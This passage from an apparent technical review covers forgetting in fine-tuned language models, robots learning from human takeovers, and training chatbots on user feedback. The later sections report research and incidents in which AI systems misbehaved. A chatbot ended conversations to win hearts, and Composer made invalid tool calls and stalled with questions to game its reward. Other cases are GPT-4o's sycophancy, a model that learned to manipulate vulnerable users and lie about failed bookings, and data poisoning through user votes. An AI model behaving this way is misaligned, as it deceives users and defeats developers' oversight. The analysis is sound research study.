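SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. The student sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text...", although it was given no text. With a 3-billion-weight model, whose teacher was too weak to help much, SDFT did worse than SFT on science questions. SDFT was four points better at 7 billion weights and seven points better at 14 billion.

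*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simple loss of supervised fine-tuning and changes the data. After each task, the current model answers some prompts from earlier tasks. Software scores the answers, keeps the best ones and mixes them into the next task's training data. Ordinary replay uses the original reference answers instead.

On a sequence of eight tasks, plain SFT gave a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model a backward transfer (the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks) of −13.93 points. On-Policy Replay improved this to −0.65 with a replay budget of 10%, but ordinary replay reached −1.37 with the same budget and had slightly higher final accuracy (66.1% against 65.9%). On-Policy Replay had a clearer advantage with a budget of 1%, where its backward transfer was −2.29 against −4.27 for ordinary replay, and its final accuracy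 was 65.5% against 62.6%.

Replaying the model's worst answers instead of its best reduced backward transfer to −3.47, well below the result for ordinary replay. The model generated these answers too, so on-policy data isn't enough by itself to limit forgetting, and the quality of the answers also matters.

SDFT had a backward transfer of −1.00 in this study without storing any old examples. However, it did poorly at learning to summarise meetings, scoring 27.8 compared with 59.7 for ordinary replay with a 1% budget. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that SDFT struggles when a task requires a very different kind of output, which fits this result. But every method in the comparison used the same learning rate, and the choice of rate may matter a great deal.

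### Training more gently

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) argues that much of the forgetting blamed on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes from poor choices of learning rate and batch size. The learning rate sets how large each change to the weights is, and the batch size is the number of examples the software averages over before each change.

They repeated the tool-use experiment from the SDFT study with the same 7-billion-weight model. Before training, the model averaged 65.0% on six abilities it already had.

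| SFT settings | Tool use | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.00005, batches of 64 | 67.35% | 54.3% |
| Learning rate 0.00001, batches of 16 | 66.32% | 63.5% |

The gentler settings gained 1.03 points less on tool use but kept 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so the 1.03-point difference is one question. A developer who looked only at the new task would still choose the first model, and the SDFT study selected its baselines this way.

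The difference was even larger for an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained on general-knowledge questions. With aggressive settings, SFT gained 9.3 points on the new task and lost 33.0 points on earlier abilities. With gentler settings, it gained 12.1 points and lost nothing. RL gained 12.0 points and lost 1.2. Gentler SFT did at least as well as RL on this model, but RL learned more and forgot less on a 1-billion-weight Llama model.

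For their main study, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights on chemistry questions, tool use and questions from the US bar exam. They tested nine earlier abilities: coding, following instructions, factual accuracy, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resisting attempts to bypass safety rules, and refusing harmful requests. They tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SFT and twice as many combinations for SDFT, which has an extra setting for how quickly the teacher follows the student.

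The table shows the 7-billion-weight model's results, in percentage points, with settings chosen for both learning and retention.

| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | SDFT gain | SDFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT is competitive on the first two tasks, but SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam. After bar-exam training, the model's mathematics score fell by about 19 points with SFT and only 2 with SDFT. SDFT also works over a wider range of learning rates before the model forgets badly, and the model usually loses less when it does. This helps developers who can do only a few trial runs.

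SDFT still needs careful tuning. Choosing its settings by bar-exam score alone would have raised that score by another 0.1 points and lowered earlier ability by another 3.1 points. *iSDFT* (2026) calls SDFT a "maximum-plasticity choice" because the teacher's probabilities are the entire training target. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tests SDFT at five or six learning rates to check that poor tuning doesn't explain the results.

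Independent results on lower learning rates are mixed. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a model's score for following instructions fell from 73.9% to 54.4% after SFT on mathematics, but only to 68.9% with a learning rate a quarter as high. Its maths scores were almost the same at both rates. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found the opposite with a 14-billion-weight model. After one pass through the data, its instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher learning rate and to 40.5% at the lower one, which also taught it less. That model had only been through pre-training, so its ability to follow instructions may have been more fragile. Since a low learning rate doesn't guarantee little forgetting, developers need to test for forgetting directly.

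### Choosing which version to keep

Joshi and colleagues propose two ways to choose between checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. Both count what the model loses as well as what it gains.

A developer can weigh new learning against forgetting by adding the gain on the new task to the average change in earlier abilities, which is usually negative. Alternatively, the developer can set a forgetting budget, which is the largest average loss they will accept, and choose the checkpoint with the largest gain on the new task that stays within it.

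Suppose a model scores 40% on a new task and averages 65% on nine earlier abilities. Training produces two checkpoints:

| | New task | Earlier abilities | Gain plus retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 70% (+30) | 59% (−6) | 24 |
| Checkpoint B | 67% (+27) | 64% (−1) | 26 |

Checkpoint A scores higher on the new task, but checkpoint B has the higher sum of gain and retention. If we allow at most 2 points of forgetting, we would also choose B. If we allow 8 points, both checkpoints qualify, so we would choose A for its higher score on the new task.

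The sum counts a point of average loss the same as a missed point of gain, which may not suit every system. A medical assistant might need a strict limit on loss, while a model that only sorts invoices could lose its skill at poetry and still do its job.

Averages can also hide serious damage. B's 1-point loss could mean that eight abilities are unchanged and the ninth has fallen by 9 points. In the chemistry experiment, SFT reduced the average by only 1.4 points, but the instruction-following score fell from 73.3% to 64.2%. Better coding offset part of that loss in the average. An operator should therefore set a separate minimum for any ability that people depend on.

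Testing nine abilities for every combination of settings takes a lot of computation. Joshi and colleagues found that testing only three (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine on each of their tasks. They also describe a search that starts with small batches, lowers the learning rate if earlier abilities fall by more than 2 points, and raises it otherwise. For SFT, this search needed 4 combinations instead of 21. Its settings were as good as the full search's on two tasks, but 2.7 points worse on the bar exam by the combined score.

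They looked for a warning sign of forgetting that wouldn't require testing old abilities, but neither the change in the weights nor the loss on the new task worked. They don't report trying KL divergence, an obvious candidate after *RL's Razor*.

### Lost knowledge or a lost habit

A model can fail a test because it has lost the knowledge it needs or because it no longer uses that knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call the second case spurious forgetting.

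Their example is Llama 2, a 2023 model now mainly of historical interest. Its score on a standard test of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0% after training on just ten examples designed to change its identity. It seemed implausible that ten examples had erased the effect of about 100,000 safety examples. To investigate, the researchers collected ten harmful requests and had the earlier version of the model write refusals, which they would use to recover the old behaviour. Chen and colleagues cite the study as showing that ten examples are enough to restore format alignment, meaning that the model again responds in the expected form.

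An operator can use the same idea after an update. Suppose a model's score on questions about tax rules has fallen from 80% to 30%. The operator trains a copy on ten old questions, then tests it on rules those questions don't cover. If the score returns to 75%, most of the knowledge must have survived, because ten examples couldn't have taught it hundreds of other rules. This conclusion is more convincing if a similar model that never learned the rules stays near its original score after training on the same ten examples. If the score doesn't recover, the knowledge may be gone, or the examples may have been badly chosen.

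Changing the form of the test can also help show what a model has lost. Joshi and colleagues found that, at the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tasks requiring a written answer and by 3 to 8 points on tasks with fixed choices. This suggests that models lose some of their ability to produce a suitable answer but keep much of their knowledge. However, the two groups of tasks test different abilities, so a fairer comparison would test the same fact in both forms.

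Spurious forgetting is easier to repair than lost knowledge, since a few old examples may be enough. Until someone repairs the model, users get the same wrong answer in both cases.

### What the evidence supports

The evidence no longer supports the claim that SFT forgets badly because it is off-policy. In the experiments that Joshi and colleagues repeated, training settings account for much of the forgetting, and they had trouble reproducing the full amount reported for SFT. An average loss of 33 points is therefore weak evidence about SFT in general unless whoever reported it also looked for settings that preserve old abilities.

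But on-policy training seems to help. *RL's Razor* is stronger evidence for this than the SDFT comparison because it compared the best trade-offs between new learning and forgetting from many settings, including those that gave up some new learning. Joshi and colleagues also found that RL did better with their smallest model and that SDFT did better on the bar exam.

The two explanations may partly overlap. Smaller weight changes could reduce forgetting by keeping the model's outputs close to those of the original model, which on-policy training also tends to do. To test this, researchers would need to compare on-policy and off-policy training at equal divergence from the original model and equal success on the new task.

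For now, SFT with a low learning rate and small batches seems a sensible starting point, with some replay if old examples are available. SDFT is worth the extra compute when SFT with these settings learns too little or still forgets too much. RL is a good option when software can score the answers reliably.

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion weights and sequences of at most eight tasks. A deployed system may go through hundreds of updates. If each update lowered scores by 1.4 points, as chemistry training did, and the losses added up, twenty updates would lower them by 28 points. Nobody has shown whether losses add up like this, so an operator should compare each new version with the original model as well as with the previous one.

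## Learning from a person who steps in to correct

On-policy training, which tends to limit forgetting in language models, has another use in robotics. A robot's actions change what it meets next, so its mistakes lead to situations that a skilled demonstrator never gets into. To learn how to get out of them, the robot needs examples from its own attempts, and a person who watches and takes over at the right moment can provide them. (Ratings from large numbers of users raise different problems and have their own section.)

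### Why copying demonstrations fails

The simplest way to teach a robot from a person is behavioural cloning. The person does the task while software records each situation and action, and the robot learns to act the same way. Suppose a car learns to stay in its lane from a driver who always kept to the middle. The recordings don't show how to steer back from the edge. If the car steers slightly wrong, it ends up somewhere the driver never was, and its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

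Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the robot gets 1% of steps wrong while it is in familiar situations. If its first mistake leaves it lost for good, it gets step $t$ wrong with probability $1-0.99^t$, and the expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right)\approx 37.$$

A robot that recovered immediately would get 1 step wrong on average. On a 200-step task, the robot that stays lost would get about 114 steps wrong, and the one that recovers would get 2.

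More demonstrations may not help a program that learns by copying them. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a kart around a track in Super Tux Kart by copying a human player. More laps of data didn't improve its driving, because the laps were much alike and didn't show how to recover from the program's mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., a program that copied an expert player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so it never showed how to get unstuck.

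### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the robot trains on the recordings.
2. The robot attempts the task itself, and software records the situations it gets into. In early rounds, the expert may control some of the steps.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The software adds the new labels to all the earlier data, and the robot trains on the whole collection.
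5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the developer keeps the version that does best in validation.

With one lap of driving per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

Ross and colleagues also compare guarantees for the two methods. Let $J$ be the total cost of a task with $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be how often the robot's action differs from the expert's. For copying,

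$$J(\text{robot})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\epsilon.$$

For DAgger, after enough rounds,

$$J(\text{robot})\le J(\text{expert})+uT\epsilon+\text{a constant}.$$

The factor $u$ measures how recoverable mistakes are. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards.

With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound on the extra cost of copying is $100^2\times 0.01=100$. The task can't cost more than 100 anyway, so this bound guarantees nothing. For DAgger, the bound is $u$ plus the constant. If an expert driver needs about three steps to get back to the middle of the lane, $u$ is about 3. But if the robot drops a porcelain cup, no expert can undo it, so $u$ could be as high as 100 and DAgger's guarantee would be no better than copying's.

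The comparison also makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because $\epsilon$ means something different in each formula. For copying, it is the error rate in situations the expert got into. For DAgger, it is the error rate in situations that successive versions of the robot got into, which are more varied and probably harder.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

Labelling is awkward for a human expert. A driver, for example, might have to turn a steering wheel that is disconnected or works only part of the time. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that people rely on feedback from the system they control. If control switches back and forth, the steering seems to lag, people overcorrect, and the robot learns from their overcorrections.

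In human-gated DAgger, the robot acts until the person thinks it is getting into danger. The person then takes over, brings it back to safety and returns control. The software records only the person's actions during these recoveries.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the program got more control. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the human-gated version had no collisions and didn't leave the road, while DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and copying had one collision and left the road six times. They warn that there was too little real-car data for these results to be statistically significant.

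Other methods let the robot request help. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), for example, has the robot request help when a situation is novel or risky, within a budget for the person's time. Such requests depend on well-calibrated confidence, which a later section covers.

### What a takeover tells the learner

Suppose the household robot is carrying a full cup, and after eight seconds its owner takes the controls and slows the arm down. The correction is evidence that the robot's last movements were bad and that the slower movement was better. The owner also did not step in during the first seven seconds or so, which is weak approval of what the robot did then.

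HG-DAgger trains only on the owner's movements, so it discards some information from the times when the owner watches and doesn't step in. Not stepping in is poor evidence that the system acted well, because the owner may have missed a fault or thought it too small to correct. A learner should therefore give it much less weight than a takeover, and no weight when nobody was watching.

Reinforcement learning can use the robot's good and bad actions as well as the person's corrections, if the robot receives a signal of whether it succeeded.

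### HIL-SERL

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) built such a system, HIL-SERL, at the University of California, Berkeley, and describe it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. For each task, an operator first spends about five minutes collecting examples of success and failure. These examples train a classifier to give a reward only when camera images show that the task is complete. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise.

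When the robot gets stuck or is about to reach a state it can't recover from, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse. The software keeps one store of demonstrations and another of practice. It adds the operator's corrections to both stores, but adds the robot's own actions only to the practice store. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store, so corrections make up a larger share of the training examples than of the data collected.

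| Task | Training time | HIL-SERL success | Baseline success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 100% | 29% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 100% | 26% |
| Assembling part of a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 100% | 41% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 100% | 2% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 100% | 46% |

Across the 12 tasks, the baselines averaged a 49.7% success rate. Ten of them used HG-DAgger, with as many attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of takeovers, and averaged 54.2%. The other two, for flipping an object and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, copied demonstrations because takeovers are impractical in those tasks. HIL-SERL was also 1.8 times as fast on average, because reinforcement learning can find quicker ways to do a task than the operator's.

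The corrections made a large difference on some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot's success rate was 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard, though it was 100% on flipping the object.

The training times include robot motion, pauses and computation, so the operator spent less time working during practice than the table suggests. Each success rate comes from 100 trials. A robot that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 100, so a score of 100% doesn't mean it never fails. Luo and colleagues trained each task from scratch and didn't test the robots in unstructured surroundings such as a home. Their results show that corrections can teach a skill quickly, but they don't show whether a robot keeps that skill while learning others.

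### Robots that make espresso and fold laundry

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied corrections to a much larger model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, describe a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Their training method, RECAP, works like this:

1. The model trains on demonstrations of the task.
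2. Robots attempt the task, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. An expert watches some attempts and takes over when necessary.
3. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
4. The software uses these predictions to label the robot's actions as good or bad. It labels every human correction as good.
5. The model trains on all the data with the labels as an extra input. When it does the task afterwards, it gets the label for a good action.

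For example, the second network might predict that 60 steps remain. If it predicts 55 after the next step, the robot is 4 steps ahead of schedule, so the action was probably good. If it predicts 80, the robot is 21 steps behind and has probably made a mistake.

The robots made double espressos, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes for a factory. On espresso and varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate compared with the same model trained on demonstrations of each task. Success rates were above 90% on all tasks except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

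For the boxes, the company collected 600 attempts without help and 360 with takeovers in each of two rounds. An expert would have spent 60 hours per round watching the attempts with takeovers if each had lasted ten minutes, the time limit for success. Box output fell after the first round but ended at twice its starting level.

It is hard to tell how much the corrections contributed. Without any takeovers, two rounds of RECAP increased output on T-shirts and shorts by 50%. In another test without them, the model learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot things it wouldn't discover by itself.

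*ReF-HIL* (2026) tests a new method for learning from takeovers against HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL on five real tasks, measuring both how much human help each method needs and how often the robot succeeds by itself. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises recent systems for applying reinforcement learning to a whole task instead of dividing it into parts.

### Do corrections survive later updates?

Amin and colleagues' method gives corrections a good chance of lasting through further training on the same task. Each round starts again from the pre-trained model and uses all the data collected for the task so far, including old corrections. They found that this helped prevent drift over several rounds. DAgger also keeps its old data. But good results on a task don't prove that the robot still follows a particular correction, especially after it has learned something else.

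Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated robot by reinforcement learning for a million steps. In the table, "supervised model" means a version trained on demonstrations.

| Method | Success in familiar scenes | Success in unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
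| Reinforcement learning without demonstration data | 75% | 64% |
| Starting from the supervised model | 87% | 69% |
| Keeping the demonstrations in training | 91% | 74% |
| Penalising distance from the supervised model | 93% | 77% |

The methods in the last two rows used the demonstrations or the supervised model only during the first 300,000 steps, and did better than just starting from the supervised model. This is a reason to keep human data in later training, but the data came from a planning program, not from human takeovers, and the test measured overall success.

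An operator can test whether the robot still follows a correction after an update. The software can save the situation in which each takeover began, and the operator can recreate a sample of these situations after every update to see what the robot does.

### When corrections go wrong

Some corrections come too late. Amin and colleagues' robot arms receive 50 commands a second, so a supervisor who takes 0.8 seconds to react lets 40 more commands through after a mistake. Signs of late correction in the logs are that the predicted time to success gets worse well before the takeover, or that takeovers often begin after something has already fallen. Running the robot more slowly during training gives people more time to react. The software should also not count the robot's actions in the last second or two before a takeover as approved. If people can't react quickly enough even at a lower speed,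 human-gated training is the wrong method, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge.

People are also inconsistent. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that even experts act partly on memory, so they may respond differently to the same situation. If one supervisor steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a robot that averages their actions will drive straight into it. An engineer can find such conflicts by looking in the logs for very different corrections in nearly identical situations. If each supervisor is consistent, the supervisors can agree on a rule. If one person's corrections vary, the engineer should check whether the situations differed in some way that the sensors missed.

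Luo and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has a greater advantage over imitation when corrections are poor, because it judges actions by their results. RECAP loses some of this protection because it labels every correction as good. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but also say that experts can't guarantee consistent quality. Having someone review corrections that were followed by failure seems safer.

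A robot can also apply a good correction too widely, as the household robot would if it learned from one porcelain cup to hold everything loosely. After the update, the logs may show fewer broken cups but more dropped mugs, and people taking over to tighten the grip. To fix this, the robot needs training examples of steel and plastic mugs that call for a firm grip, not more porcelain cups. Kelly and colleagues point out that a person has information that the learner lacks. Here that may include the cup's material, in which case the robot also needs a sensor or a written label to identify it.

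Tired supervisors make all of these problems worse. An operator can check for tiredness by sorting the logs by time since the start of a shift. If reactions get slower and missed failures increase towards the end of most shifts, the supervisors probably need shorter shifts and more breaks. If this happens on only one day, the robot's tasks may have been harder that day.

Finally, a supervisor may stop watching, and the resulting drop in takeovers can look like progress. Luo and colleagues track the share of time steps under human control and treat a decline as a sign that the robot is improving. That is reasonable when an attentive researcher stands next to the robot, but risky in a warehouse after several uneventful weeks.

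A supervisor may take over from a robot less often because the robot has improved or because the supervisor is missing more problems. Suppose a robot needs rescuing in 20 out of 100 attempts, and its supervisor takes over in 18 of these. A month later, the supervisor takes over in only 6 out of 100. If the robot has improved and needs rescuing just 7 times, 1 attempt fails. If it still needs rescuing 20 times, 14 attempts fail. The operator therefore has to count failures without a takeover as well as takeovers. Someone other than the supervisor, or an automatic check, should record these failures, since a person who misses a mistake may also miss its result.

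A robot's overall success rate can be misleading because it includes attempts that the supervisor rescued. Luo and colleagues note that the true success rate of their HG-DAgger baseline was probably lower than its training curve showed. Regular test runs without help give a fairer measure. The operator can also have the robot make a harmless mistake now and then to see whether the supervisor reacts. If the supervisor doesn't, the software should stop treating their silence as approval, at least for the period since they last caught a mistake.

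## Learning from the feedback of many users

A robot's supervisor watches whole attempts, knows the task and can demonstrate a better action, but the users of a chatbot or code editor are busy with their own work. A few rate answers, many more accept or ignore suggestions, and the developer can turn these responses into training data almost for free. But the data record what users approved of, which may not be correct.

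### From clicks to a training signal

Explicit feedback is a judgement a user gives on purpose, such as a rating or a complaint. Implicit feedback is ordinary behaviour that the software treats as a judgement.

| What the user does | How the software can use it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs up or thumbs down | As a reward or a penalty | Most users never click |
| Accepts a suggestion | As a reward | The user may not have checked it |
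| Edits an answer | As evidence that the new version is better | The user may have changed their mind about the task |
| Complains in the next message | As a penalty | The answer may have been true but unwelcome |
| Does nothing | As a rejection, or not at all | The user may have been away |

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding plugin that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. It therefore records a rejection even if the programmer only stopped to answer the phone.

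A developer can use these signals directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. If the signals are rare, the developer can first train a reward model, a second network that predicts how users would react to an answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* with heart reactions to Meta's chatbot, which only about 0.1% of its messages get. They trained the reward model on a million examples, then trained versions of the chatbot to score well on predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety.

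They tested each version on at least a million live prompts. The most strongly optimized version received 28% more hearts (about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000), but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A milder version gained 9.7% more hearts and lost 4% in helpfulness. Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, and the strongly optimized version started ending conversations too early. It used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%, and sometimes said it turn after turn. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way the developer didn't intend. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

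The people who react may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 80% of users like a plain answer, and 1 in 1,000 of them gives it a heart. Only 60% like a gushing answer, but 1 in 500 of them gives it a heart. If 100,000 people see each answer, the plain one gets 80 hearts and the gushing one gets 120. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, warns that the conversations people choose to rate aren't typical and may include too many problematic ones.

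### Hostile users

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot. Within 24 hours, a coordinated group of users exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked, and Tay posted offensive messages until Microsoft took it offline. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* adds that Tay began by parroting users and later produced offensive posts of its own. Microsoft's post doesn't identify the vulnerability, so it's hard to tell how much of the offensive content Tay had learned to produce and how much it was repeating.

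An attack through votes could be much less obvious than what happened to Tay, which everyone could see. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 7 billion weights on a mixture of ordinary votes and an attacker's votes. The attacker could only write prompts and rate the answers, as any user can. In one test, with 100 hostile votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, a model chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because hostile votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

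False facts were much harder to plant when the model had to write its own answers. Even when half of 10,000 votes were hostile, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. When 200 of 2,000 votes were hostile, the resulting model wrote the vulnerable pattern in 60% of its solutions. These experiments used small, open models, and companies may have safeguards that the experiments lacked.

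### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model can also learn bad behaviour from users who mean no harm. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too focused on pleasing users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

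OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the effects.

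The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests before release. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on different groups of users, the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call". Its A/B tests use thumbs ratings among other measures, so they partly measured the same approval that the model had been trained to win.

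By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. (A later section covers release tests and rollback in general.)

### How much correctness has to count

Suppose users approve of a frank answer 60% of the time and it is right 90% of the time. They approve of a flattering answer 75% of the time, but it is right only 60% of the time. The developer trains the model on

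$$\text{reward}=\text{approval}+w\times\text{correctness}.$$

On average, the frank answer scores $0.60+0.90w$ and the flattering one scores $0.75+0.60w$. The frank answer scores higher only if $0.30w>0.15$, that is, if $w>0.5$. With no weight on correctness, training favours the flattering answer.

With $w=0.8$, the frank answer scores 1.32 and the flattering one 1.23. If an update adds a second reward based on ratings, approval counts twice, and the frank answer scores 1.92 while the flattering one scores 1.98. The weight on correctness is still 0.8, but it would now have to be greater than 1 for the frank answer to score higher. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update describes a similar effect.

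### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor trains its coding models on what programmers do with their suggestions. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

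$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion, among other things.

Given the 21% drop in suggestions and 28% rise in acceptance rate mentioned earlier, programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

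*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes similar training for Composer, which carries out longer coding tasks. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from live use, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights and releases the new version if tests show no significant decline. In an A/B test, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, but whether an edit remains in the code is a better measure of its quality than whether someone pressed Tab to accept it.

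Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and the software originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. People usually want a system to ask when it is unsure, so this could have been mistaken for good behaviour. Cursor noticed the problem in its monitoring and changed the reward before Composer stopped making most of its edits.

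Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use, because real users have work to finish and will notice them. This is true of faults that users can see, such as a missing edit, but a programmer may well accept insecure code that runs. However, Cursor says that creating artificial training tasks on a large scale can also cause unexpected reward hacking.

### Singling out users who can be manipulated

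Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what might happen if a developer trained a chatbot to please its users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, now dated, and had other language models play the users. The conversations were therapy-like talks, ticket bookings that failed because of a software error, requests for advice about harmful actions, and political questions. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback, then collected new ones.

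The chatbot had already received safety training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging violence and drug use, agreeing with extreme political views and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then had only a vulnerable 2% of the therapy users reward it. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

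A made-up example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose most users approve of sound advice 70% of the time and of harmful encouragement 20% of the time, while the vulnerable 2% approve of sound advice 40% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. Giving everyone sound advice gets 69.4% approval overall, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets 21.4%. Giving harmful encouragement only to the vulnerable 2% and sound advice to everyone else gets 70.4%. Compared with sound advice for everyone, the developer would see approval rise by one percentage point and would probably take it for a small improvement.

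Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted the 2%. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety data into the training, but this did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. The added data did improve the test scores, which could give a developer false confidence.

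The study's obvious weakness is that its users were simulated, partly because testing real people would have raised ethical problems. Williams and colleagues also gave the vulnerable users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible, although they found the same effect without this clue.

Later evidence supports part of their argument. The GPT-4o update and Meta's use of heart reactions suggest that training on real users' approval can make a model flatter them or chase reactions, but neither case shows a model singling out vulnerable people. *Who's in Charge?* found that about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Beliefs were most often distorted by validating what the user already thought. Among rated conversations, the potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late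 2025, but the study couldn't attribute the increase to any single cause. The targeting that Williams and colleagues found is a plausible danger in live systems, but this evidence doesn't establish that it happens.

### Remedies and their limits

A developer can reward correctness separately, using an independent check such as running the code, consulting a reliable source or asking an expert. But checkers make mistakes. In the example of the frank and flattering answers, suppose the checker misjudges 20% of answers. It then passes 74% of frank answers and 56% of flattering ones, so $w$ has to be greater than 0.83 instead of 0.5. Personal advice often has no correct answer to check against. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned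 to talk users out of booking instead.

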